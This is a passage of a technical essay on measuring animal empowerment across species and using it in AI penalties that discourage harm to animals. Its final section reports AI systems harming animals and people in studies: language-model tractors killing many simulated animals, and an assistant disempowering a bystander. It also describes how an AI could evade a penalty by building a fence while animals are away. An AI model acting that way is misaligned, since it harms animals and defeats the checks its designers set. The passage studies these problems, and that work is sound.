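3. For each action, measure how far its readings differ from that average:

$$d(a)=\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)}{q(s)}.$$

Staying gives log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. Jumping gives 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208.

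4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power *d(a)*, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Staying rises to 0.536 and jumping falls to 0.464.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average of *d(a)*, which is the current estimate of empowerment, hardly changes.

| Updates | Probability of staying | Probability of jumping | *d* for staying | *d* for jumping | Estimate (bits) |
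|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

At the limit, both actions have the same *d*, so shifting probability from one to the other can't raise the score. The mouse's empowerment is 0.322 bits.

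Giving every action the same probability and skipping the search can underestimate empowerment, even though the first estimate was already close here. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, but the empowerment is 1 bit. The estimate would be too low for a similar reason if a mouse had dozens of syllables that left it in the same place.

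### Ten million sequences

The algorithm needs the probabilities for every sequence of actions. Five actions over ten steps give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences. A mouse's 40 syllables give about 10¹⁶ sequences over ten steps, which cover only three seconds. In the version that Jung and colleagues use, the work in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences, so going from five steps to ten with five actions multiplies the work by nearly ten million.

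Testing every sequence would also take too long. At one second per action, trying all 9,765,625 sequences once would take about three years without a break, and estimating probabilities would require repeating each sequence many times.

Jung and colleagues instead learn what single actions do. Their program records the state, the action and the next state, fits a model to these records, and applies it repeatedly to predict several steps ahead. This requires far less data, but it assumes that the state includes everything that affects the next step. If the state leaves out tiredness, the model will predict the same result for a mouse's tenth jump in a row as for its first.

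Their program also passes only the average prediction from one step to the next, which understates how uncertain the final result is. They consider the error negligible over the three or five steps they use. But for the honeybee following a fixed plan in gusty wind, this shortcut would include only the last gust and raise the ten-second score from 1.73 to 3.33 bits, the same as for a bee that corrects its course.

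### Approximations and their assumptions

For continuous quantities such as position and speed, step 3 of the algorithm becomes an integral that is hard to calculate. Jung and colleagues estimate it by drawing random outcomes for each action sequence and averaging over them, assuming the outcomes follow a bell curve. Sampling outcomes does not reduce the number of sequences, so for longer horizons a modeller would have to sample the sequences too. Leaving out sequences can lower the true capacity but never raise it.

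A faster method assumes that the reading depends linearly on the actions, with bell-curve noise added. The calculation then splits the link between actions and readings into independent channels. If channel *i* has gain *gᵢ* and the noise has variance 1, empowerment is

$$C=\max_{P_1+P_2+\dots\,\le\,P}\ \sum_i \tfrac12\log_2(1+g_iP_i),$$

where *P* limits the average squared strength of the actions and *Pᵢ* is the share that goes to channel *i*. The modeller has to choose *P*, and the choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose a mouse is either in a corridor with a firm floor, where it has one channel with a gain of 15, or in an open area of loose sawdust, where it has two channels with a gain of 3 each. With *P* = 1, the corridor scores 2.00 bits and the open area 1.32. With *P* = 10, the corridor scores 3.62 bits and the open area 4.00. Salge and colleagues report a similar reversal for a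 simulated pendulum.

The linear assumption is a serious problem for modelling fenced animals. In a linear model, pushing twice as hard always has twice the effect, so the model cannot represent an animal that stops at a wall or finds a gate. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that the method blurs the sudden appearance of new options, such as being able to push a box.

Neural networks can represent more complicated effects. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, use them to predict a bell curve for each action, then fit another bell curve to the outcomes of all the actions together. This avoids the Blahut–Arimoto search. They tested the method on a simulated pendulum whose dynamics they already knew, which is much easier than having to learn a mouse's dynamics. The second bell curve can fit poorly. If a mouse at a fork always ends up 10 centimetres to the left or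 right, give or take 1 centimetre, it has 1 bit of empowerment. A single bell curve over both arms would also cover the space between them, so the calculation would give 3.33 bits.

Another approach trains a network to guess the action from the reading. If *q(a | s)* is the probability the network gives to action *a* after reading *s*, then

$$I(A;S)\ \ge\ H(A)+\text{average of }\log_2 q(A\mid S).$$

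The right-hand side is a variational bound, which a program can raise by improving the network's guesses and the choice of actions together. In the shelf example with the best action probabilities, a perfect network assigns a probability of 1 to the mouse having jumped if it is on the shelf, and 0.25 if it is on the floor. The bound then equals the true 0.32 bits. If the network instead assigns 0.5 when the mouse is on the floor, the bound is only 0.17 bits. A low score may therefore mean either that the animal has little control or that the network needs more training.

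### Keeping a few sequences and extending them

"Impoverished" empowerment, the method by which Anthony and colleagues limit how many sequences an agent keeps, can also reach longer horizons. The program selects a few short sequences, extends each by every possible short sequence, selects again, and repeats. *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (Anthony, 2017) describes a walker that has four moves and looks 15 steps ahead. The method works in three rounds of five steps and keeps 16 sequences after each round, so it examines 33,792 sequences in all, compared with more than a billion for the full search.

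On open ground, the routes it kept included the four compass directions and led to over half of the farthest corners the walker could reach. In a four-room setting, the routes did not always lead to different rooms when every move succeeded. They spread out more when each move had a 5 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, because destinations that are far apart are harder to confuse.

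The method assumes that the best long routes begin with good short ones. An elephant, however, might have to follow a narrow gully for hours to reach a large plain. If the method discards the gully in the first round, it will not find the plain.

It is also better at finding routes than at producing scores. With 16 sequences left at the end, the score can't exceed 4 bits, but on open ground the walker can reach 256 cells in 15 steps, which gives 8 bits. Anthony and colleagues say they stopped computing empowerment as a measure of how desirable a state is and instead picked out useful patterns of action. A modeller who wants to know how much a fence reduces an elephant's empowerment still needs the score.

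### What the animal could do and what it believes it could do

Klyubin and colleagues' objective and subjective scores differ in what they assume about the agent's knowledge of its starting state. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, apply the same terms to the world model, which can contain either the environment's real probabilities or the agent's beliefs about them. Their simulated agent starts in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and a shock in the other. It can enter either arm, where it then stays, or first visit a cue that shows which arm has the cheese.

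Before the agent visits the cue, left and right have the same expected results, so they count as one action, and the score is 1 bit. After the visit, all three actions have different expected results, so the score is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Once the agent has entered an arm, the score is zero. Wilson and colleagues gave the agent correct beliefs about how the maze works, so by their definitions, its subjective and objective scores are the same. But an observer who already knew where the cheese was would compute 1.585 bits from the start.

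An animal's beliefs can be wrong as well as incomplete. A mouse that has just walked into a live trap may expect to walk out again, in which case its subjective empowerment is high even though its objective empowerment is close to zero. Objective empowerment seems better for detecting harm, since the mouse has already lost its options. Subjective empowerment is probably more useful for predicting what the mouse will do next.

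Subjective empowerment is easy to compute only when the modeller knows the agent's beliefs. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, simulated agents keep an explicit probability that each of two places has food, and update it when they visit. Researchers would have to infer a mouse's beliefs from its choices, but a mouse that avoids a tunnel may think it is blocked or may dislike it. Telling these two explanations apart requires assumptions about what the mouse wants.

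The objective score has a similar weakness in practice, because researchers never have the true probabilities and must estimate them. Salge and colleagues point out that uncertainty in a model lowers the computed score, and that real randomness is hard to distinguish from a lack of knowledge. If a model makes only vague predictions about a stretch of land because the modeller knows little about it, an elephant there will appear to have little control.

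### Where a world model could come from

A modeller can return a simulated body to the same starting state and try any sequence of joint commands, including ones that no real mouse has performed. This is the most direct way to estimate the effects of interventions, and it removes the problem of common causes. But the results may not hold for a real mouse. Errors in the simulated muscle strength or grip can determine whether the simulated mouse gets over a wall, and a model of the body provides no information about cats, other mice or where the food is.

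Experiments on captive animals can test such predictions. Researchers can train a mouse to turn left or right according to a tone, then pick the tone at random. As long as the mouse follows the tone, neither its hunger nor the time of day determines which way it turns. In *C. elegans*, researchers can make the worm reverse directly by using light to activate genetically modified nerve cells. Researchers can also open and close a door on random days to see how this changes where an animal can go. Such experiments cover only a few actions, and a cage may lack much of what the animal could affect in the wild.

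For elephants, much of the evidence comes from tracking. Ecologists fit movement models to tracks to estimate where an animal will probably go next, given the terrain. These probabilities describe the animal's choices, but calculating empowerment requires the results of each possible choice. If elephants never cross a steep ridge, a movement model gives crossing a probability near zero, whether the ridge is impassable or merely unattractive. Tracks are more useful for setting a minimum on what an animal can do. An elephant that once walked 40 kilometres in a day could do so, even if it usually walks ten. A new fence can also serve as a natural experiment if nothing else changed at the same time.

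The best world model would probably combine a simulation of movement, experiments to check it, and tracks to rule out simulated limits that real animals exceed. This is much more practical for a worm or a mouse than for an elephant.

### Few observations and many bins

Even with randomly chosen actions, a small sample makes an animal seem to have control it lacks. Suppose a mouse tries each of eight actions once, and the sensor model sorts its location into one of 1,000 bins. If the actions have no effect and each trial leaves the mouse in a random bin, the eight readings will almost certainly all differ. Each action then seems to have a distinct result, and the computed score is 3 bits. Salge and colleagues warn that this can happen in every state, which makes the scores useless for comparing places.

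With plenty of observations, a standard approximation for the upward bias in the mutual information is

$$\frac{(k-1)(m-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where *k* is the number of actions, *m* the number of possible readings and *N* the number of observations. For 40 syllables and 10,000 observations, or about 50 minutes of recording, the bias is roughly 0.05 bits with 20 location bins and 0.3 bits with 100. For sequences of two syllables, *k* rises to 1,600. Keeping the bias at 0.05 bits with 20 bins would then take more than 400,000 observations, or nearly three days of continuous recording, all from comparable starting states. The search for the maximum adds to the bias because it favours actions whose results looked distinctive by luck.

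Using fewer bins reduces the bias but can hide real effects. Unequal bins that each contain about the same number of observations use the data more evenly. Salge and colleagues advise fixing the bins in advance and using the same ones for all states, since otherwise differences between states may come from the bins. More robust ways of estimating mutual information exist, but one of the best known is unsuitable here because the Blahut–Arimoto search keeps changing the action probabilities on which the estimate depends.

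A modeller can check for the bias by randomly shuffling the action labels and recomputing the score. Any empowerment that remains must come from the small sample. But this check does not detect a common cause. With enough days of data, the elephant's shuffled records would give a score close to zero, while the real records would still give 0.53 bits of control over the rain.

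## How far do scores and rankings move across very different species?

No published study appears to have computed *n*-step empowerment for several real species. Salge and colleagues describe a hypothesis that would call for such comparisons, that natural adaptation tends to raise an organism's empowerment. They suggest testing it by evolving simulated creatures for some other purpose and checking whether their empowerment rises. So far, the evidence on how scores would behave across species as different as a nematode and an elephant comes from one robot and some simple calculations.

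### One robot dog, many scores

Klyubin and colleagues sorted 1,000 recorded head tilts from a Sony AIBO robot dog into equal bins, using from two to 15 bins, and did the same with the distance readings. They computed a score for each combination of bin counts, and the scores ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits depending only on the number of bins.

Some of this spread is unavoidable, because two bins can carry at most 1 bit and a score of 2.03 bits needs at least five bins each for the tilts and the readings. The small sample explains little of it, since the standard approximation for the upward bias gives only about 0.14 bits with 15 bins of each kind. Accounting for whether a book was in front of the dog changed the range to 0.61 to 2.15 bits. At both ends, the number of bins mattered far more than the book.

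Newer work on simulated bodies with many joints supports the same conclusion. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) reports that maximising empowerment is sensitive to how the program represents the world, but leaves open how the two are related.

### Two animals on an open grid

The choice of horizon can reverse the ranking of two animals even when they have the same actions and sensor. Suppose animals P and Q both live on the endless grid, with the walker's five actions and exact sense of position. P takes ten steps a minute and lives for a month (43,200 minutes). Q takes one step a minute and lives for 600 months (50 years).

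| Horizon | Steps for P | Steps for Q | P (bits) | Q (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps | 10 | 10 | 7.79 | 7.79 |
| Ten minutes | 100 | 10 | 14.30 | 7.79 |
| 1 percent of a lifespan | 4,320 | 259,200 | 25.15 | 36.97 |
| 1 percent of a lifespan, in a closed room of 10,000 cells | 4,320 | 259,200 | 13.29 | 13.29 |

On the open grid, the number of cells an animal can reach grows roughly with the square of the number of steps it takes. The gap between two animals' scores is therefore about twice the logarithm of the ratio of their steps. Over 1 percent of a lifespan, Q takes 60 times as many steps as P, so it scores about 11.8 bits higher. This difference disappears in the closed room, because 198 steps are enough to get from any cell to any other in a room of 100 × 100 cells.

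Over ten minutes, the room reduces P's lead much less. Starting from the middle, P can reach all 10,000 cells in its 100 steps and scores 13.29 bits, while Q still scores 7.79. So walls can produce a tie under one horizon and leave a large gap under another.

Each of these horizons gives the animals an equal number of actions, amount of time or share of a life. The formula gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others. Simulations by Schneider and colleagues also suggest that the best number of steps depends on the environment. If that holds for animals, giving P and Q the same number of steps could suit one habitat better than the other.

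### Four species in one simple model

A simple model shows how large these effects could be for the worm, the bee, the mouse and the elephant. Suppose an animal senses only which patch of its range it is in, and the horizon is long enough for it to reach any patch. Its score is then saturated, at

$$\mathfrak{E}=\log_2\frac{\text{area of the range}}{\text{area of the smallest patch the animal distinguishes}}.$$

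If the range and the patch have the same shape, this equals twice the logarithm of the ratio of the range's width to the patch's width. The table uses the range widths and body lengths given earlier, on the assumption that each animal can distinguish patches one body length wide. The scores are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

| Animal | Width of range | Width of patch | Number of patches | Score (bits) |
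|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 5 cm | 1 mm | 2,500 | 11.29 |
| Honeybee | 12 km | 1.5 cm | 640 billion | 39.22 |
| House mouse | 10 m | 8 cm | 15,625 | 13.93 |
| African elephant | 36 km | 6 m | 36 million | 25.10 |

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time and then all three. The patch becomes ten times wider or narrower. The range varies from 1 to 50 centimetres for the worm, 2 to 20 kilometres for the bee, 3 to 100 metres for the mouse and 8 to 113 kilometres for the elephant. The elephant's limits correspond to areas of 50 and 10,000 square kilometres, while the other animals' limits are rough guesses. For the one-minute horizon, each animal starts in the middle of its range, moves at its usual travel speed and can turn after each patch.

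| Animal | Starting score | Wider or narrower patch | Narrower or wider range | One-minute horizon | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 11.29 | 4.64 to 17.93 | 6.64 to 17.93 | 8.29 | 0 to 24.58 |
| Honeybee | 39.22 | 32.58 to 45.86 | 34.05 to 40.69 | 30.55 | 23.90 to 47.34 |
| House mouse | 13.93 | 7.29 to 20.58 | 10.46 to 20.58 | 13.93 | 3.81 to 27.22 |
| African elephant | 25.10 | 18.46 to 31.75 | 20.76 to 28.40 | 7.79 | 2.32 to 35.05 |

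A tenfold change in patch width always moves the score by 6.64 bits, because it changes the number of patches a hundredfold. This shift is almost half the mouse's starting score but only a sixth of the bee's. The one-minute horizon doesn't change the mouse's score, because the mouse can reach any part of its range within a minute. It moves the elephant from second place to last, because an elephant walks only ten times its own length in a minute.

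In the last column, the ranges overlap for every pair of species, so a modeller who can choose the settings freely could rank any of the four above any other. If both animals in a pair have the same horizon, the bee stays ahead of the mouse and the worm in every case in the table. But that lead depends on patches no wider than 15 centimetres, and a bee seems unlikely to know its position that precisely everywhere within 6 kilometres of the hive. With patches 10 metres wide, the bee's long-horizon score would be 20.46 bits, below the elephant's starting score. With patches 100 metres wide, it would be 13.81 bits, just below the mouse's.

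The model also omits nearly everything an animal can do besides change its location. It doesn't count a mouse digging a burrow, or a bee building comb or flying higher. If an elephant could either push over or leave standing each of 20 trees, that would add up to 20 bits, almost as much as its location across its whole range. The model has no walls, predators, accidents or hunger, and it treats patches with and without water the same.

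Including more of what animals can affect would make the model more complete, but it might not make the score a better guide to their interests. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* proves that the option with the highest empowerment can offer a person unlimited influence over things that are irrelevant to every goal they might have. The paper also reports simulations of random one-step environments, which compared empowerment with how reliably a person could attain their goals and with how much the outcome revealed about which goal they were pursuing. The measures were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time. These simulations covered one agent at a time and did not involve the further difficulty of comparing different bodies.

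### One resolution for a worm and an elephant

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) gives the most explicit rules for comparing different systems, written with AI systems and robots in mind. Modellers must report the resolution or noise model, hold it fixed across the systems they compare, and state the horizon and how they count energy use. Even then, Takahashi and Hayashi describe the resulting numbers as relative to a benchmark rather than universal.

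The table shows what happens if one patch width applies to all four species.

| Width of patch | *C. elegans* | House mouse | Honeybee | African elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 11.29 | 26.58 | 47.03 | 50.20 |
| 1 m | 0 | 6.64 | 27.10 | 30.27 |
| One body length | 11.29 | 13.93 | 39.22 | 25.10 |

If the patches are the same width for every animal, the animals rank in order of the size of their ranges, with the elephant first. Neither 1 millimetre nor 1 metre suits all four animals. Patches of 1 millimetre imply that an elephant can tell where it is to the nearest millimetre across 36 kilometres. With patches of 1 metre, the worm's whole piece of fruit fits in a single patch, so the worm's empowerment is zero even before anything has happened to it.

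The rule can still work if the modeller separates two meanings of "resolution", the width of the program's bins and how finely an animal can perceive. Bin width is a convention, so it makes sense to use the same one for every animal, but giving every animal the same perceptual resolution would erase a real difference between their bodies. The modeller could use bins of a tenth of a millimetre for all four species and build each animal's perceptual blur into its sensor model. The elephant's score would then depend on what elephants can distinguish, and the fine bins would add almost nothing to it.

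This seems the fairest reading of the requirement, but it depends heavily on measurements of perception, which are better for some species than for others. The results for single cells in the honeybee's eye and for whole bees differed by a factor of at least eight. An error of that size in the width of a patch would change the score by 6 bits.

The horizon needs the same care, because keeping it fixed could mean using the same number of seconds, steps or lifetimes. P and Q show that the ranking can depend on which one the modeller picks.

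### Bits per second

Dividing the score by the horizon does not reliably put fast and slow animals on one scale. Klyubin and colleagues point out that empowerment on a fully observable grid grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the rate falls as the horizon gets longer. On the open grid, P's rate is 7.79 bits per minute over one minute, 1.43 over ten minutes and 0.06 over 1 percent of its life.

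Ranking by rate can also give a different order from ranking by score. With a horizon of 1 percent of lifespan, Q scores 11.8 bits more than P, but P's rate per minute is about 400 times Q's because P's horizon is much shorter. In the closed room, where the scores are equal, P's rate is 600 times as high.

The modeller could avoid the horizon problem by using the rate for a single step. With the walker's five actions and steps of one body length, the elephant has 0.39 bits per second, the worm 0.46, the mouse 5.8 and the bee about 1,080. These figures differ only because the animals travel different numbers of body lengths per second.

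Whether a second is the right unit is a philosophical question. If a bee experiences more in a second than an elephant does, one could divide by some measure of experienced time, which would shrink the bee's lead. One candidate is the flicker fusion rate, the frequency at which a flickering light starts to look steady. Jason Schukraft, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, examined it in *Does Critical Flicker-Fusion Frequency Track the Subjective Experience of Time?* (2020) and found its link to experienced time uncertain. Fast vision may help an animal fly without giving it more experience per second.

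### Bits per joule

Takahashi and Hayashi propose measuring how much control a system gets for its energy. Their empowerment per joule is

$$\eta=\sup_{p(a^n)}\frac{I(A^n;S)}{\text{average energy cost of }A^n},$$

where "sup" means the highest value the ratio can approach over all ways of choosing the actions. The answer depends on which energy the modeller counts.

Suppose a mouse can sit still or jump onto a shelf, its jumps always succeed, and it senses where it is. A jump takes 1 joule, and the modeller counts sitting as free. If the mouse jumps half the time, it gets 1 bit and uses 0.5 joules on average, which is 2 bits per joule. If it jumps one time in ten, the ratio is 4.7, and if it jumps one time in a hundred, it is 8.1. The ratio keeps rising as jumps become rarer, so it has no maximum.

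Suppose the modeller also counts the energy the mouse needs to stay alive, say 1 joule over the same period. Sitting then uses 1 joule and jumping uses 2, and the highest possible ratio is 0.69 bits per joule, when the mouse jumps 38 percent of the time. Takahashi and Hayashi recommend counting total energy by default for anything with a body, and reporting the energy for idling separately where possible. They also prefer a curve to a single ratio, showing the highest empowerment the system can have at each limit on energy use, which avoids dividing by an energy value close to zero.

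Dividing an animal's empowerment by its total energy use makes the score depend on body size. A mammal's resting energy use rises roughly with the three-quarters power of its mass, which gives about 0.18 watts for a 20-gram mouse and 1,700 watts for a 4,000-kilogram elephant. If both had the same empowerment over the same period, the mouse would have about 9,500 times as many bits per joule.

That would be a strange measure of how much an animal's options matter, though it may fairly describe efficiency, which Takahashi and Hayashi set out to measure. A mouse in a cold room burns more energy to keep warm, so its bits per joule fall even if it can do everything it could before. A hungry animal that saves energy by slowing its metabolism could raise its bits per joule while its situation gets worse. Going slowly can also reduce the energy used per bit, which is one reason to report bits per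 second alongside bits per joule, as Takahashi and Hayashi advise.

### A share of the maximum

A score in bits can be converted to a percentage of the obvious maximum, the ceiling set by the number of action sequences, so that every animal could score up to 100. But this percentage can fall when an animal gains an ability. Diagonal moves raise the grid walker's ceiling much more than its score in bits, so over ten steps its percentage falls from 34 to 28.

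Another possible maximum is the best score available anywhere in the animal's surroundings. This fails in small spaces, because a mouse in an empty cage scores 100 percent everywhere once its score saturates.

Economists use a similar method for people's preferences, the zero–one rule, which gives each person's worst outcome a value of 0 and their best a value of 1. This assumes that everyone's scale is the same length. Philosophers who compare welfare across species disagree about whether that assumption holds for animals. *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), edited by Bob Fischer, uses the term "welfare range" for the difference between the best and worst welfare an individual can have. If an elephant's range is wider than a worm's, the two are not equally well off when each is at 80 percent of its maximum. Tatjana Višak, in *Capacity for Welfare across Species* (2022), questions the common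 view that species differ in how well off their members can be. If she is right, equal percentages may represent equal welfare.

Empowerment can't settle this dispute, because even the widest possible spread of an animal's scores, in bits, would measure its range of options rather than its range of welfare. A large robot vacuum cleaner in a warehouse could have a wider range of scores than a mouse and still have no welfare.

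### A share of the animal's own baseline

The modeller could instead compare each animal's life with a normal life for its species. A caged mouse would then score low because its range is small for a mouse, regardless of how large an elephant's range is. This resembles Martha Nussbaum's approach in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), which judges how well an animal is doing by the form of life characteristic of its species.

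Because the score is a logarithm, the percentage of it that an animal keeps after losing habitat depends on how many patches its range contained at the start. If each of the four animals loses 99 percent of the area of its range, each loses 6.64 bits, but the worm keeps 41 percent of its starting score, the mouse 52 percent, the elephant 74 percent and the bee 83 percent. The bee keeps the largest share only because its range was modeled with so many patches. With patches a tenth as wide, the mouse would keep 68 percent instead of 52. The number of bits lost doesn't depend on patch width in this example, so losses in bits may be easier to compare across species than score levels.

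The score also depends on which life is chosen as the baseline. A laboratory mouse may have spent its whole life in a cage, as its ancestors did for a hundred generations. It scores 100 percent in the cage if the baseline is its own past, but much less if the baseline is the life of a wild mouse, though it may lack some skills a wild mouse needs.

Jeff McMahan raised a difficulty for species baselines in "Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice" (1996). He imagined a chimpanzee that becomes far more intelligent than other chimpanzees and then loses that added intelligence through brain damage. The chimpanzee is then normal for its species, but it seems better to compare it with its own earlier life and say that it has suffered a serious misfortune. A baseline taken from the individual's past would capture this loss but would miss the deprivation of an animal that has always been caged.

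### Averaging over the scales

If a modeller can't choose between scales and averages the relative scores they give, the ranking can depend on which animal serves as the unit. Suppose the modeller thinks patches of 1.5 centimetres and 100 metres are equally likely to be right for the bee, and keeps the elephant's at 6 metres. With the elephant as the unit, the bee scores either 1.56 or 0.55, which averages 1.06 and puts the bee ahead. With the bee as the unit, the elephant scores either 0.64 or 1.82, which averages 1.23 and puts the elephant ahead.

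Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of animal suffering, described this problem for people unsure how much weight to give brains of different sizes. It is a version of the two-envelopes paradox in probability theory. Averaging the bee's two scores in bits gives 26.5, against the elephant's 25.1, but this assumes a bit is worth the same under both models of the bee.

A common unit doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable across species. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses a base-2 logarithm to measure a person's power in bits, then applies a further transformation when combining several people's scores. The bits were a convenient intermediate step, and how to weigh the scores against one another was a separate decision.

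Heitzig and Potham make that decision explicit for humans. They want total power to rise whenever some power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one. They also hold that some losses to one person can't be offset by any gain to an equally powerful person. Both principles require knowing who starts with more power. Applied to a bee and a mouse, the transfer principle would favour the mouse if the bee distinguishes patches of 1.5 centimetres, and the bee if it distinguishes only patches of 100 metres.

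## What do these choices do to an AI penalty that protects animals?

A designer can discourage an AI system from harming animals by subtracting a penalty from its task reward. If the penalty depends on the animals' empowerment, the modeller's choices of actions, sensors and horizon affect what the system does. For example, if the computed loss of empowerment from a fence is zero, the penalty gives the system no reason to put the fence somewhere else.

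### Penalties based on the AI's own options

Researchers first designed penalties of this type to prevent side effects in general, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state of the world, *sₜ*, with a baseline state, *s′ₜ*. Their penalty is the average fall in how easily the AI can reach each possible state *s*:

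$$d=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\bigl(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\bigr).$$

Breaking a vase puts every state with that vase intact out of reach, and breaking a hundred puts many more out of reach.

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachability with the ability to earn rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the AI a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its task and penalise any change in how well it could pursue them:

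$$\sum_i\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|.$$

Here *Qᵢ(s, a)* is the most reward of type *i* the AI could expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to prevent side effects.

Both penalties measure the AI's own options. If an AI locks a mouse in a box that the AI can reopen at any time, it loses almost none of those options, even though the mouse loses nearly all of its own.

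### Adding up the animals' losses

A penalty based on the animals' own options could give the AI a total reward of

$$r(a)-\lambda\sum_i w_i\,\max\bigl(0,\ \mathfrak{E}_i^{\varnothing}-\mathfrak{E}_i^{a}\bigr),$$

where *r(a)* is the task reward, 𝔈ᵢ^∅ is the empowerment of animal *i* if the AI does nothing, and 𝔈ᵢ^*a* is its empowerment if the AI takes action *a*. The weight *wᵢ* sets how much that animal counts, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. This fits a general form that Krakovna and colleagues describe, a weighted sum of falls in value against a baseline.

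No one appears to have deployed or tested such a penalty for animals. The closest test, in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), uses simulated people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and boxes. They trained the assistant to help the user, then measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps. The trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly moving assistant did in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on the trained assistant's abilities and objective.

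In a further experiment, the assistant maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also reduced the user's reward. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally but say there is no ground truth for the weights. The assistant would also need to know what actions each bystander can take, which they say may be unrealistic, and which is even harder when the bystander is a mouse.

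*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems spare animals without such a penalty. Nine language models directed simulated tractors and could either drive over an animal or swerve, which usually used slightly more fuel. They killed between 0.4 and 98.8 percent of the animals. When the researchers removed an instruction to behave morally, the rate rose above 84 percent in all six reasoning models they compared. This is a reason to want protection that depends less on the wording of a prompt, but a tractor running over a pig is much easier to recognise as harm than a gradual loss of an animal's options.

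### What the baseline charges for

If the baseline were the state of the world when the AI started, the AI would be penalised for every later loss, including a worker bee dying of old age. It would then have an incentive to interfere with nature, for instance by keeping cats away from mice. Krakovna and colleagues found the same problem in a simulated sushi restaurant, where an AI with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

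They and Turner and colleagues therefore favour comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But this can miss delayed effects. If the AI puts down slow poison, the mouse is still healthy at the next step, and by the time it dies, its death is part of the baseline. Both groups address this by simulating what would happen after the action and after inaction. This means predicting what the mouse will do for the next few days, so the model has to include its habits again.

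An inaction baseline also doesn't count harm that the AI leaves in place. In one of Yang and colleagues' layouts, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moves the box. They count this as disempowerment because their reference assistant moves at random and might free the bystander. Measured against inaction, the loss would be zero, as it would be for a mouse already trapped when the AI arrived.

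### A fence five columns away

Suppose an AI builds a long straight fence that removes every cell five or more columns east of the grid walker. With its usual five actions, the walker could have reached 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells in *n* steps, and from four steps on, the fence removes (*n* − 4)² of them. The loss is therefore

$$\log_2\frac{2n^2+2n+1}{2n^2+2n+1-(n-4)^2}.$$

The table compares the results for a sensor that reports the exact cell and one that reports only the 2 × 2 block. The fence runs along the edge of the blocks.

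| Steps | Exact cell, before and after (bits) | Loss | 2 × 2 block, before and after (bits) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.36, 5.36 | 0 | 3.91, 3.91 | 0 |
| 10 | 7.79, 7.53 | 0.26 | 6.04, 5.75 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 14.30, 13.42 | 0.88 | 12.33, 11.45 | 0.88 |

The loss from this fence grows from zero at short horizons to nearly 1 bit at long ones, where the fence takes away nearly half of the cells within reach.

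Resolution matters much less here. The coarser sensor lowers the 100-step scores by about 2 bits both before and after the fence, so the loss hardly changes. If the fence instead runs through the middle of a column of blocks, the losses are 0.21 bits at ten steps and 0.86 bits at 100. The smaller effect of resolution on losses is a good reason to base a penalty on them rather than on levels.

The advantage shrinks or disappears with some sensors. If the sensor gives no reading half the time, every score and every loss halves, so the 100-step loss is 0.44 bits. If the walker senses its exact position only within five cells of where it starts, and gets the same "out of range" reading everywhere else, the fence removes one of 62 readings. The 100-step loss is then 0.02 bits, even though the walker has lost almost half its land. If the sensor reports only which 21 × 21 block the walker is in,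 and the walker starts at the centre of a block, the ten-step score is zero with or without the fence.

When an animal dies, the loss again depends on resolution, because a dead animal scores zero and so loses its whole previous score. In the simple model of the four species, the loss from killing a mouse is 13.93 bits if the mouse can distinguish patches 8 centimetres wide, and 20.58 bits if it can distinguish patches a tenth as wide. The loss also depends on resolution when an animal is sealed into a space so small that its score falls to almost zero.

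The loss also depends on where the animal is. At a horizon of four steps, the AI can build the fence without a penalty as long as the walker is five columns away. If the AI compares each action only with inaction at that moment, it will not incur one later either, because when the walker arrives, both branches of the comparison include the fence. An AI could therefore avoid the penalty by building while the elephants are elsewhere. To prevent this, the modeller would have to average over the places the elephants are likely to visit, or simulate far enough ahead for them to come back.

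### Harms the penalty leaves out

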